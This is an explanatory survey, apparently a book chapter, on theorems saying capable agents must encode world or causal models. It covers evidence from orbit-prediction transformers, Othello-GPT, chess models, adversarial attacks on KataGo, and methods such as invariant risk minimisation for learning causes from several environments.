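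A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. A cleaning robot's goal might be to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or to do the same with the rooms in the opposite order. The theorem says that the policy of a sufficiently capable agent determines a model of the environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

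- P is the true probability that a particular action, taken in a particular state, leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues write it P_ss′(a), for a move from state s to state s′ under action a.
- P̂ is the estimate of P that somebody can extract from the agent's policy.
- n is the maximum depth of the goals the agent can handle, meaning the number of subgoals in a sequence. It must be greater than 1.
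- δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. On every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable probability.

The proof again relies on finding the point where a choice flips. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a box with probability P. The investigator asks for 50 attempts and makes the robot commit, through its first action, to either at most k successes or more than k. A perfect agent commits to the more probable result, so as k increases, it switches when k reaches the median number of successes. If it switches at k = 15, then P is about 15/50, or 0.3. Each attempt uses two subgoals (returning to the box and gripping, then getting the required outcome), so 50 attempts plus the first action make a goal of depth 101.

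A higher failure rate δ lets the switch occur further from the median, but for any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goal length n increases. So even an agent that often fails must have a very accurate model if it stays within that failure rate, relative to the best possible performance, on long enough goals.

In practice, an agent may do well on most goals but fail completely on some, which makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed in this way in a simulated environment with 20 states. They could still extract a model with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

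The length of the goals is essential. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, so it behaves the same whether two actions reach the goal 90% and 80% of the time or 2% and 1% of the time.

This doesn't contradict the 2024 theorem, in which the agent makes only one decision. That agent has to choose well under many different shifts, which forces it to learn about causes. The two theorems also recover different models. Suppose a boiler's pressure and its gauge reading always change together. A robot could plan perfectly without knowing which one causes the other, because it only needs to predict both. If somebody jammed the gauge, the robot would need to know which was the cause. Richens and colleagues conclude that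 adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one.

### Why rare transitions can stay unlearned

The error bound depends on P itself. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) that can handle goals of depth 101, it gives:

| True probability P | Maximum error | Error relative to P |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.071 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 42% |
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 141% |
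| 0.001 | 0.0045 | 447% |

An error of 0.0045 is more than four times the true probability of a one-in-a-thousand event, so the extracted model could omit the event entirely. Reducing the maximum error to a tenth of that probability would require goals with a depth of about 200,000.

Suppose the gripper crushes the box once in every 1,000 attempts. There is a 95% chance that 50 attempts include no crushed box, so a perfect agent commits to "none", exactly as it would if crushing were impossible. It would do the same for any event with a probability below about 1.4% per attempt.

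This limit applies only to those particular questions. Other goals of the same depth can test more. If the robot could also toss a fair coin, the investigator could make it choose between crushing a box in one attempt and tossing ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A perfect agent would have to know which was more probable. So an agent optimal for every goal of depth 101 might have to know a lot about rare events.

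But goals that depend on a rare event are unusual. If an avoidable hazard would ruin one job in 1,000, a system that ignores it still succeeds 99.9% as often as the best possible system, so a system with a failure rate of 0.1% or more may know nothing about the hazard. Richens and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their bound: imperfect agents, and agents with limited horizons, need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. This is a problem for edge cases, because the theorem guarantees least about the transitions with the least training data.

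### Decisions with consequences, hidden states and memory

The 2024 theorem assumes that decisions don't affect the environment, which excludes most control tasks. When a car brakes, for example, it changes what the driver behind it does. Richens and Everitt used this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs and expected the result to hold without it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

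Real agents also choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the 2025 theorem to such agents, provided that their failure rate is below one half. With a failure rate of one half, an agent could choose its first action by coin toss, and its choices would reveal nothing. For deterministic agents that observe the full state, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each a choice between two sequences. With these goals, the extracted probabilities become accurate faster as the goals get longer. But at depth 101, even if the agent performed perfectly on these goals, the procedure still could not distinguish an event with a probability below about 5.6% from an impossible one.

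The result for partly hidden environments holds even if the agent can't see anything, which Cifuentes acknowledges is odd. This is because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The best strategy is to make a well-informed first choice and then move at random until the required states turn up. There is no penalty for taking a long time, because the theorem sets no time limit. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. The result is considerably weaker for most real systems, because they learn from feedback about things somebody can observe.

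*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of low regret on every goal with one of low average regret over a range of tests. Each test is a bet on whether an event will happen after a given series of actions. If the event has a 90% probability, an agent that always bets against it has a regret of 0.89 on that test, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probability is 51%, the same mistake gives a regret of only 0.04. Low average regret therefore implies that the agent can tell which outcome is more likely when the odds are lopsided, but implies little about whether it can do so when they are nearly even.

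This leads to a theorem about memory. Suppose a car's cameras show the same parked van on two occasions, but a child ran behind it two seconds before one of them. Somebody is 90% likely to step out on that occasion and 10% likely on the other. A system whose memory doesn't distinguish the two must bet badly on at least one. Nayebi proves that its average regret is then at least 0.44 times the share of tests that depend on distinguishing such a pair. If that share is one in 1,000, the minimum regret is 0.00044. A system with an average regret of 0.001 might therefore have no memory of the child in any of these cases.

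Yamin and colleagues reach a related result for agents that must work out which environment they are in. If two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, a sufficiently good agent must have different memories in each. For example, a driver on a dark road has to remember the earlier skid that distinguished ice from rain, but needn't distinguish ice from packed snow if both call for the same driving. The less often an agent reaches the point in question, the closer to perfect it must be for the theorem to apply.

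Some world models are not causal models. Nayebi shows that when choosing an action amounts to an intervention, an agent with low average regret in a fully observed environment must encode roughly what its actions do. But except in special cases, such as environments without randomness, this encoding is not enough to answer counterfactual questions about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, apply the usual warning about confounders to world models learned from records. A model that predicts the next state from the current state and the recorded action predicts the effect of taking that action only if there is no unmeasured confounder and the records include each action in the relevant states.

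### Which narrow systems meet the premises

The theorems assume good performance under a wide range of conditions, which is hard to verify. With ten two-valued variables, an intervention can leave each variable alone, fix it at either value or reverse it, which gives 4^10, or about a million, combinations before counting mixtures of interventions. No test of a real system covers anywhere near that many. Testers can sample the interventions, but a good average score on a sample is a weaker premise than low regret under all of them.

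Many narrow systems also face too few shifts to need a causal model. Suppose the gate is the only thing that ever changes for the route planner. The valley road earns 0.7 with the gate open and 0.9 with it shut, both more than the hill road's 0.6. A planner that always chooses the valley road then has zero regret in every condition, although it contains no information about gates or floods. The investigator learned so much from the planner only because she could also flood the road on purpose. If the river is so high one winter that the valley road floods on half the days when the gate is open, the road earns only 0.5 with the gate open, less than the hill road, but the constant planner keeps sending vans down it.

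Familiar kinds of narrow system fall roughly into place as follows, although real ones satisfy the formal conditions only approximately.

| System | What it has to handle | What low regret would require |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier for one hospital | Few shifts | Possibly no causal model |
| X-ray classifier for any hospital | Many shifts in patients, scanners and treatment | A model of what affects the disease and the image |
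| Chess program | One goal under fixed rules | Neither theorem applies directly |
| Warehouse robot that runs any series of errands | Many long goals in one building | A model of what its actions do there |
| Car that drives anywhere | Many shifts and many goals | A broad causal model of traffic |

The theorem applies only to agents that will pursue any goal the investigator names. Winning at chess takes long sequences of moves, but a chess program pursues only one goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The program may still have a good world model, but finding out requires examining it.

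*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent that performs well on tasks involving a restricted set of actions encodes a partial world model covering those actions. This version of the result may be the most natural one for narrow systems. A robot that only pushes boxes, and does so competently, must model what pushing does, but its competence is no evidence that it can predict what would happen if it lifted one.

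The 2024 theorem implies that, in almost all tasks, a system without an adequate causal model of its task will do worse than it could under some local shift. The theorem doesn't identify the shift or its probability. For the constant route planner, the shift is an unusually wet winter, which could come next month or not for fifty years. The theorem also assumes that each variable has a fixed list of possible values and that a shift can only change their probabilities. It therefore covers rare values and new combinations of familiar ones, but not a flood deeper than any on the list.

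## What models of orbits, games and molecules have learned

Under the necessity theorems, a system that performs well across enough shifts or goals must encode a causal model. Whether any trained network meets that condition is an empirical question. Researchers have mostly studied it in small worlds, such as simulated planets and board games, where they know the exact rules and can compare them with what a network has learned.

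### How an inductive bias probe works

Many rules fit any small set of examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to pick some of them over others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this tendency to test pretrained models. If a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello has learned to treat a game as a position on a board, it should also learn new tasks in terms of positions.

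To run the test, the researchers label each board position 0 or 1 by coin toss. They fine-tune the model on 100 partial games with these labels, then ask it to label other partial games. They repeat this 100 times, with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the pretrained model each time. Two games with the same moves in a different order can reach the same position, and a model that works with positions should give both the same label.

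The label of an unseen position is a coin toss, so no single answer is right or wrong. What matters is the pattern across all 100 copies, which two scores summarise:

- R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in the same state)
- D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ are in different states)

Here m(x) is a copy's answer for input x. R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero, so the probe needs both scores.

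When the state is continuous, as with planets, the model is compared with an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state directly. If the oracle gives two inputs similar answers across many small datasets, the model should too.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (an R² above 0.9999). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

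In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of that state, fine-tuned a copy of the network on each, and compared the copies with the oracle. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict force vectors for the orbits of the planets in our solar system, giving it the true vector at 1% of the points. It predicted the other vectors badly. Their direction should have been easy to predict, because the force always points from the planet to the sun and the network had both positions. An oracle that looked up the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

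For the strength of the force, they used a larger set of 10,000 solar systems and then ran a symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the network's outputs. They repeated this on five random samples, which they called galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
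| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The distance r doesn't appear in three of the five formulas. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time from the oracle's predictions, so the search could find it. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are erratic, it may return a different one for each sample. The table is therefore good evidence that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that the network contains five separate laws.

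A simpler setup didn't help. When the researchers trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and tested it on orbits for which it had already seen some of the answers, the best formula was m₁/exp(r).

These results are only indirect evidence of whether the network can predict the effects of interventions. Predicting what would happen if a planet moved closer to its star requires something like a force law, but these experiments did not test the network on such a change.

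### A network that fits ellipses and one that computes forces

Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained their shape with a force. A network could predict orbits by fitting an ellipse or by calculating the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that three design choices affect which method it learns.

To give a network orbital positions, Vafa and colleagues divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random initial code, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network with a linear probe, which tries to reconstruct a quantity as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, and recovered the bins' coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clouds. A network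 with such a poor map of space can hardly calculate distances. Using fewer bins improved the map, and giving the network continuous coordinates removed the need to learn one.

Continuous coordinates cause a different problem, which the second change addresses. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it takes its own outputs as input, and small errors grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set. Without noise, they could do worse than bins, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

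Even so, the network didn't compute forces accurately until Liu and colleagues made a third change and limited how many past positions it could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two are enough if the star's mass is known:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's last movement unchanged, and the last term adds the star's pull. G is the gravitational constant and M is the star's mass.

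| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Long-range predictions | less accurate | more accurate |

The network with the long memory predicted orbits more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. Anyone choosing between the networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that fits ellipses over the one that calculates the force, which physicists regard as the cause of the motion.

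The mechanism would matter if, for example, a passing object gave the planet a sudden push. Once two new positions were available, the formula above would be accurate again, while a curve fitted to 100 positions would still mostly follow the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that learning the force allows a model to generalise far beyond its training data.

The force network also never had to learn the causal effect of the star's mass, because every orbit in its training data had the same value of GM. If somebody doubled the mass, two positions wouldn't reveal the change, and the network would presumably calculate the force for the original mass. Vafa and colleagues made their task harder by varying the star's mass, so a memory of two positions would not have been enough.

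### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe finds only what researchers think to look for. Liu and colleagues tested for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had already described them, and they acknowledge that researchers would have no such hints when probing a network trained on an unknown system. The force can be calculated from the internal numbers of Liu and colleagues' network, but the network never outputs a law.

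Researchers can read a quantity from a network that doesn't use it. The ellipse network's R² of about 0.9 for the force would seem high without the 0.999 for comparison. To find out whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to either change it inside the network and see whether the output changes accordingly, or test the network's behaviour directly.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) pretrained several versions of an orbit network and fine-tuned each on a few force labels per orbit. They then scored how closely the predicted forces matched the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the two are at right angles. A standard network scored 0.337. The best version, which used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its internal state should change over time, scored 0.544. When the researchers doubled the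 star's mass without further training, the scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413.

This is closer to a real intervention test, but an easy one, because the force points towards the star whatever the star's mass. Christou and colleagues point out that further tests need to check whether the predicted strength changes with mass. The force comparison also used only one pretraining run of each version.

Adding a component that computes how bodies move relative to each other made the models' orbit forecasts more accurate, cutting the position error from 0.203 to 0.063. But it also increased the drift in the planets' angular momentum, which real orbits conserve, from 0.45 to 0.61 on the researchers' scale.

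Video models do better in a test with an applied force. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) examines how they make objects swing when something shakes them. The model Wan, trained only on computer-generated lamps, made the lamp in a real photograph swing with the timing predicted by the equation of motion, although nothing in its training rewarded correct physics. However, it failed to produce a swing when given only a single starting frame.

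### Board positions inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours all over the board, but a transcript lists only the squares where players put their discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million transcripts of random legal games. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

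Memorisation couldn't explain the low error rate. When the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on ordinary games rose only to 0.02%. They then trained nonlinear probes to read the colour of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

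The researchers also edited Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. While the model was processing a game, they adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's next-move predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made without the edit. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

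This is much better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network uses the encoded board to choose its moves. The impossible boards are also relevant to the third test, whether a system stays accurate when familiar correlations break, although the researchers created those boards inside the network rather than through play.

Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. Li and colleagues' linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong when discs were labelled by colour, but a linear probe is sufficient when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move or to the opponent. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a linear representation of the board even in a network with a single layer, and shows that this representation influences the next move in certain layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*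 (2025) describes a two-step process in which the network updates its representation of the board and then computes which moves are legal. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found similar board features in seven language models.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that a decoded board only describes the current state, without the mechanism that generates the moves, and that it is specific to one game. The second objection matters less for a narrow system, which only has to play one game.

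### The same board on a new task

Inductive bias probes give less favorable results for Othello models. Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on Othello and on a simpler problem, in which a marker in a row of five positions moves left, moves right or stays put. They compared pretrained networks with networks that learned the same small tasks from scratch.

| Network (untrained → pretrained) | Row, R-IB | Row, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
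|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

An LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running state, as the more recent Mamba-2 also does. In the row problem, pretraining raised every score except the transformer's D-IB, but the pretrained networks scored lower as the researchers added positions. In Othello, pretraining made every network worse at telling boards apart.

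All five networks almost always predicted legal moves in both worlds, but predicting legal moves can be a weak test. In the row problem, staying put is always legal, so a network that predicted it every time would score 100% without tracking the marker.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the Othello scores arise because many different boards allow the same next moves, and training a network only to predict moves does less to make it tell those boards apart. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

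These results are consistent with the editing experiments, because a network can use an encoded board to choose legal moves without relying on it when it learns something else from 100 examples. With more training, it can still use that information for new tasks. In a separate test, a pretrained transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, against 75% for an untrained one. The probe's scores also depend on the number of examples. With 500 instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB rose to 0.85 while its R-IB fell to 0.58.

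### Legal chess until an opponent goes looking

Average accuracy can hide failures that an opponent can find. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 language models on chess games and tested whether any was sound, meaning that it never predicted an illegal move after any legal sequence. The models with the most training data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. The researchers then had each model play Black against an opponent that chose the legal move after which the model put the highest probability on an illegal reply.

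None of the 24 chess models was sound. For most of them, the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in nearly every game. A model trained on 16 million human games did better from familiar openings, where the opponent succeeded in about 39% of games. That rose to 67% when games began with 20 random legal moves, and to 86% with 60. The rules of chess are the same after a strange opening, so the model clearly fails the third test.

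Many models also suddenly became unreliable once a game went beyond 150 moves, the maximum length in their training data. The number of moves played doesn't affect how a bishop moves, so these models fail the second test too, which requires a system to ignore irrelevant factors.

Balogh and Jelasity could decode the board from the chess models too, but the decoded board seemed to have little effect on the moves the models predicted. They used another opponent, which chose moves meant to make the decoded board wrong, and examined the illegal moves the models then predicted. In models trained on the larger datasets, more than 80% of these moves were also illegal on the decoded board, so the network contained enough information to reject them.

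The apparent conflict with the Othello result may come from the difference in methods. Balogh and Jelasity decoded the board from the last layer, by which point a network's move is largely determined, whereas Li and colleagues changed the network's representation of the board from the middle layers onwards. The chess experiments therefore don't rule out that the network uses a representation of the board in earlier layers.

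### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

These chess models had to learn the rules from transcripts. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has the rules built in and searches thousands of possible continuations before each move. In a narrow sense it has a perfect causal model of the game, because it can calculate exactly how any move will change the board. It learned to evaluate the resulting positions by playing against itself.

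Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first got KataGo to pass too early, but a simple added rule stopped this. The second exploited a deeper weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move, although it lost to human amateurs.

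KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. More search helped only slowly. With 10 million search steps per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. Other people used it to beat several more leading programs.

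KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old opponent stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix the problem more thoroughly:

- Continued training on ring positions left a May 2024 version that a new opponent beat 56% of the time, even at 65,536 steps per move.
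- Nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender produced a program that beat nearly all earlier attackers. A new one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at 512 steps.
- Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, didn't remove the weakness either.

Most of the successful attacks still used rings, which differed in size or contents in ways that human players handle easily. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer cautions against reading much into which variant an attacker finds, because there are combinatorially many possible ring fights. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself is rarely pushed to explore positions that neither player would create.

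Go is an unusually clear example of the third test. The rules stayed the same and every move was legal, but the opponent steered the game to positions where KataGo's usual signs of a safe group were no longer reliable. KataGo had an exact model of what each move does, but it could not search far enough ahead to do without its learned judgement. Such rings rarely arise in ordinary games, so the weakness is a poor guide to KataGo's results against people who don't know the trick.

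### One molecule, two notations

Chemists can write the same molecule in several ways, for example as a systematic name or as a string of symbols for its atoms and bonds. Yan and colleagues, cited by Vafa and colleagues, found that language models make inconsistent predictions when the same molecule is written in different ways. The notation doesn't change how a molecule behaves, so these models fail the second test. The result doesn't show whether they could predict the effects of altering the molecule itself, which would be a version of the first test.

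## Training a narrow model to separate causes from correlates

The networks trained on orbits and board games predicted well without reliably learning what caused what, and more data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. Engineers can supply the missing information by comparing data from several environments, deliberately changing some inputs, or building in a known mechanism.

### Looking for relationships that hold everywhere

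Suppose a model estimates a district's current electricity demand from the outdoor heat and the temperature of the district's transformers. Heat raises demand because people switch on air conditioning, and demand warms the transformers. The transformer reading is therefore an effect of demand. In standardised units:

demand = heat + e

reading = demand + u

Here e is everything else that affects demand, with a variance of 1, and u is noise that depends on how the district cools its transformers. The variance of u is 0.5 in the North district and 2 in the South. Heat has a variance of 1 in both districts, but its mean is one unit higher in the South.

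The best formula is ⅓ heat + ⅔ reading in the North and ⅔ heat + ⅓ reading in the South, because the readings are noisier in the South. But the best formula that uses only heat is the same in both districts, and its errors have the same spread.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) presents a procedure based on this kind of stability. It tests every subset of the features to see whether the best prediction from that subset, and the spread of errors around it, are the same in every environment. It returns the features common to all the subsets that pass. In the example, only heat by itself passes. The empty subset fails because demand is higher in the South.

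If the user sets the error rate at 5%, there is at most a 5% chance that the procedure returns a feature that isn't a direct cause. This holds if the data include all the direct causes and the environments don't change how demand responds to them. The procedure can still miss causes. If the two districts were equally hot, the empty subset would pass too, and the procedure would return no features. Checking every subset also becomes slow as features are added, since 30 features have more than a billion subsets.

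In a photograph, the causes aren't separate columns that a program can include or leave out. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore have a network learn a set of features Φ and a predictor w that uses them. They require the same w to be the best predictor in every environment:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R^e(·∘Φ) in every environment e

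R^e is the average error in environment e. This is hard to compute, so in practice they add a penalty to ordinary training. With f for the whole network's output, the training objective becomes

Σ_e [ R^e(f) + λ · (d/dw R^e(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

The penalty measures how much scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would change the error in each environment. Ordinary training on both districts together gives the formula 5/9 heat + 4/9 reading. Its error in the North would fall if its outputs were 11% larger, and its error in the South would fall if they were 6% smaller, so its penalty is above zero. The only formula with no penalty, apart from one that always outputs zero, uses heat alone.

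### Why ordinary training often transfers better

Two districts are enough in this example because only one feature is unreliable. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that in a linear setting, the method can need more environments than there are independent unreliable features. An X-ray has many such features, but a hospital network may have only five sites. For nonlinear models, the paper shows that a network can nearly satisfy the objective on its training environments and still rely on shortcuts when inputs differ enough from the training data, which is when a user would most want the method to work.

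The early experiments were also discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped propose invariant risk minimisation, built the DomainBed benchmark for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They gave every method the same kind of network and comparable tuning, and found that ordinary training on the pooled data did about as well as the specialised methods.

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the underlying idea more directly in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?* They took 16 prediction tasks on tabular data, in areas such as health and employment, and picked out the features that plausibly cause the outcome. On every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only those features, both in the original domain and in new ones.

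The electricity example shows how this can happen. The table gives the average squared error in a new district for different levels of noise in its transformer readings. The training districts had noise variances of 0.5 and 2.

| Noise variance in the new district | Heat only | Heat and reading (5/9, 4/9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.28 |

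The causal formula does better only if the new district is well outside the range of the training districts. Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that differences between real domains are often smaller than that. Their results are less informative about edge cases, which hardly affect average accuracy and may be more like the last row. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports a pattern like the one in the table. Its causally motivated method was merely competitive on average but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain.

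*When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes failures under distribution shift to confounding, which could also explain why models do better with non-causal features. For example, public holidays lower both electricity demand and road traffic. If the data doesn't record holidays, traffic may be a model's only sign of one, so including it can improve predictions of demand even though traffic doesn't cause demand.

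*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two other reasons why ordinary training often does better. The available environments usually don't determine which features are stable, and even a correct set of stable features may predict poorly in a particular new place. In the paper's example, a model predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms, and must work in a population with a different skin tone. The change affects how one symptom looks, but nobody knows whether it affects the other. Leaving out both symptoms is safe, but including the second would improve the predictions if the change doesn't affect it.

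One proposal is to use a few labelled cases from the new population to choose between the candidate feature sets. For linear models, this provably works if the best set's error is lower than the others' by at least about log(m)/n, where m is the number of candidate sets and n is the number of labelled cases. There must also be plenty of data from the old population, and the two populations can't be too different. When the difference in error is much smaller than log(m)/n, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the choice, even with unlimited data from the old population.

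With 20 features and a target excess error of 0.01, learning from the new population alone takes on the order of 2,000 labelled cases, while choosing between good candidates might take about 20, ignoring constant factors. Kostin and colleagues also show that large shifts make the candidates easier to tell apart, so causal knowledge helps most when conditions have changed a lot. But this approach needs labelled cases from after the change, so it can't help with an emergency that happens only once.

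### Changing one input at a time

If an engineer warms a transformer with a heater, electricity demand doesn't change. From this one experiment, the engineer can tell the direction of causation without comparing districts.

Interventions also help when the direction of causation is known but two causes move together. In a linear regression, if two inputs have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated effect is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs. At r = 0.99, it takes about 50 times as much data to estimate the effects equally well. At r = 1, no amount of data is enough, because attributing the whole effect to either input fits the data equally well.

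If an experimenter sets the two inputs independently and at random, their correlation, r, falls to about zero. As in a randomised trial, this also removes confounding, even by variables nobody has measured. The experimenter doesn't have to try every combination, but the results are reliable only within the range of values tried.

A robot that can push objects around all day can easily collect such data, but collecting them is expensive or unethical when the input is a drug dose or a car's distance from a cyclist. Engineers then have to rely on simulators, which may model that input's effect incorrectly.

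### Learning to experiment from recordings

A system can also learn how to run experiments without running any during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who first experimented on a set of variables and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents could act only at test time, but they were then able to discover and use causal links that had never appeared in the recordings.

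This is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem because the recordings contain the expert's interventions and the agent collects new interventional data at test time. The strategy it learns from the recordings is to change something, see what happens, and then act on the result. For example, a repair robot could learn from videos to flip one switch at a time, and then use that strategy to find the faulty circuit in a building whose wiring matches none of the videos.

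In a more complex environment, the agents needed help from explanations in words. With these, they could generalise correctly even from training data in which two features were perfectly confounded, because an explanation can identify which feature mattered when the recorded actions alone cannot. Lampinen and colleagues caution that learning by acting can be substantially more effective, that confounding remains a challenge for passive learners, and that their environments were simplified.

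The strategy also works only in edge cases where the system has time for a harmless experiment. A robot can test an unfamiliar switch before relying on it, but a car can't usefully test how a pedestrian responds to being nearly hit.

Natural fluctuations can sometimes take the place of experiments. In a system with random disturbances, a chance rise in one variable can resemble a small push, and averaging what follows many such rises shows what the push would do. Physicists call the exact version of this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. *Physics constraints and response validation in discrete-time reduced-order modeling* (Falasca and Zanna, 2026) uses the theorem to check whether a learned model responds correctly to small pushes, and to find candidate causal links. Falasca and Zanna include these links in training only after they have passed separate checks.

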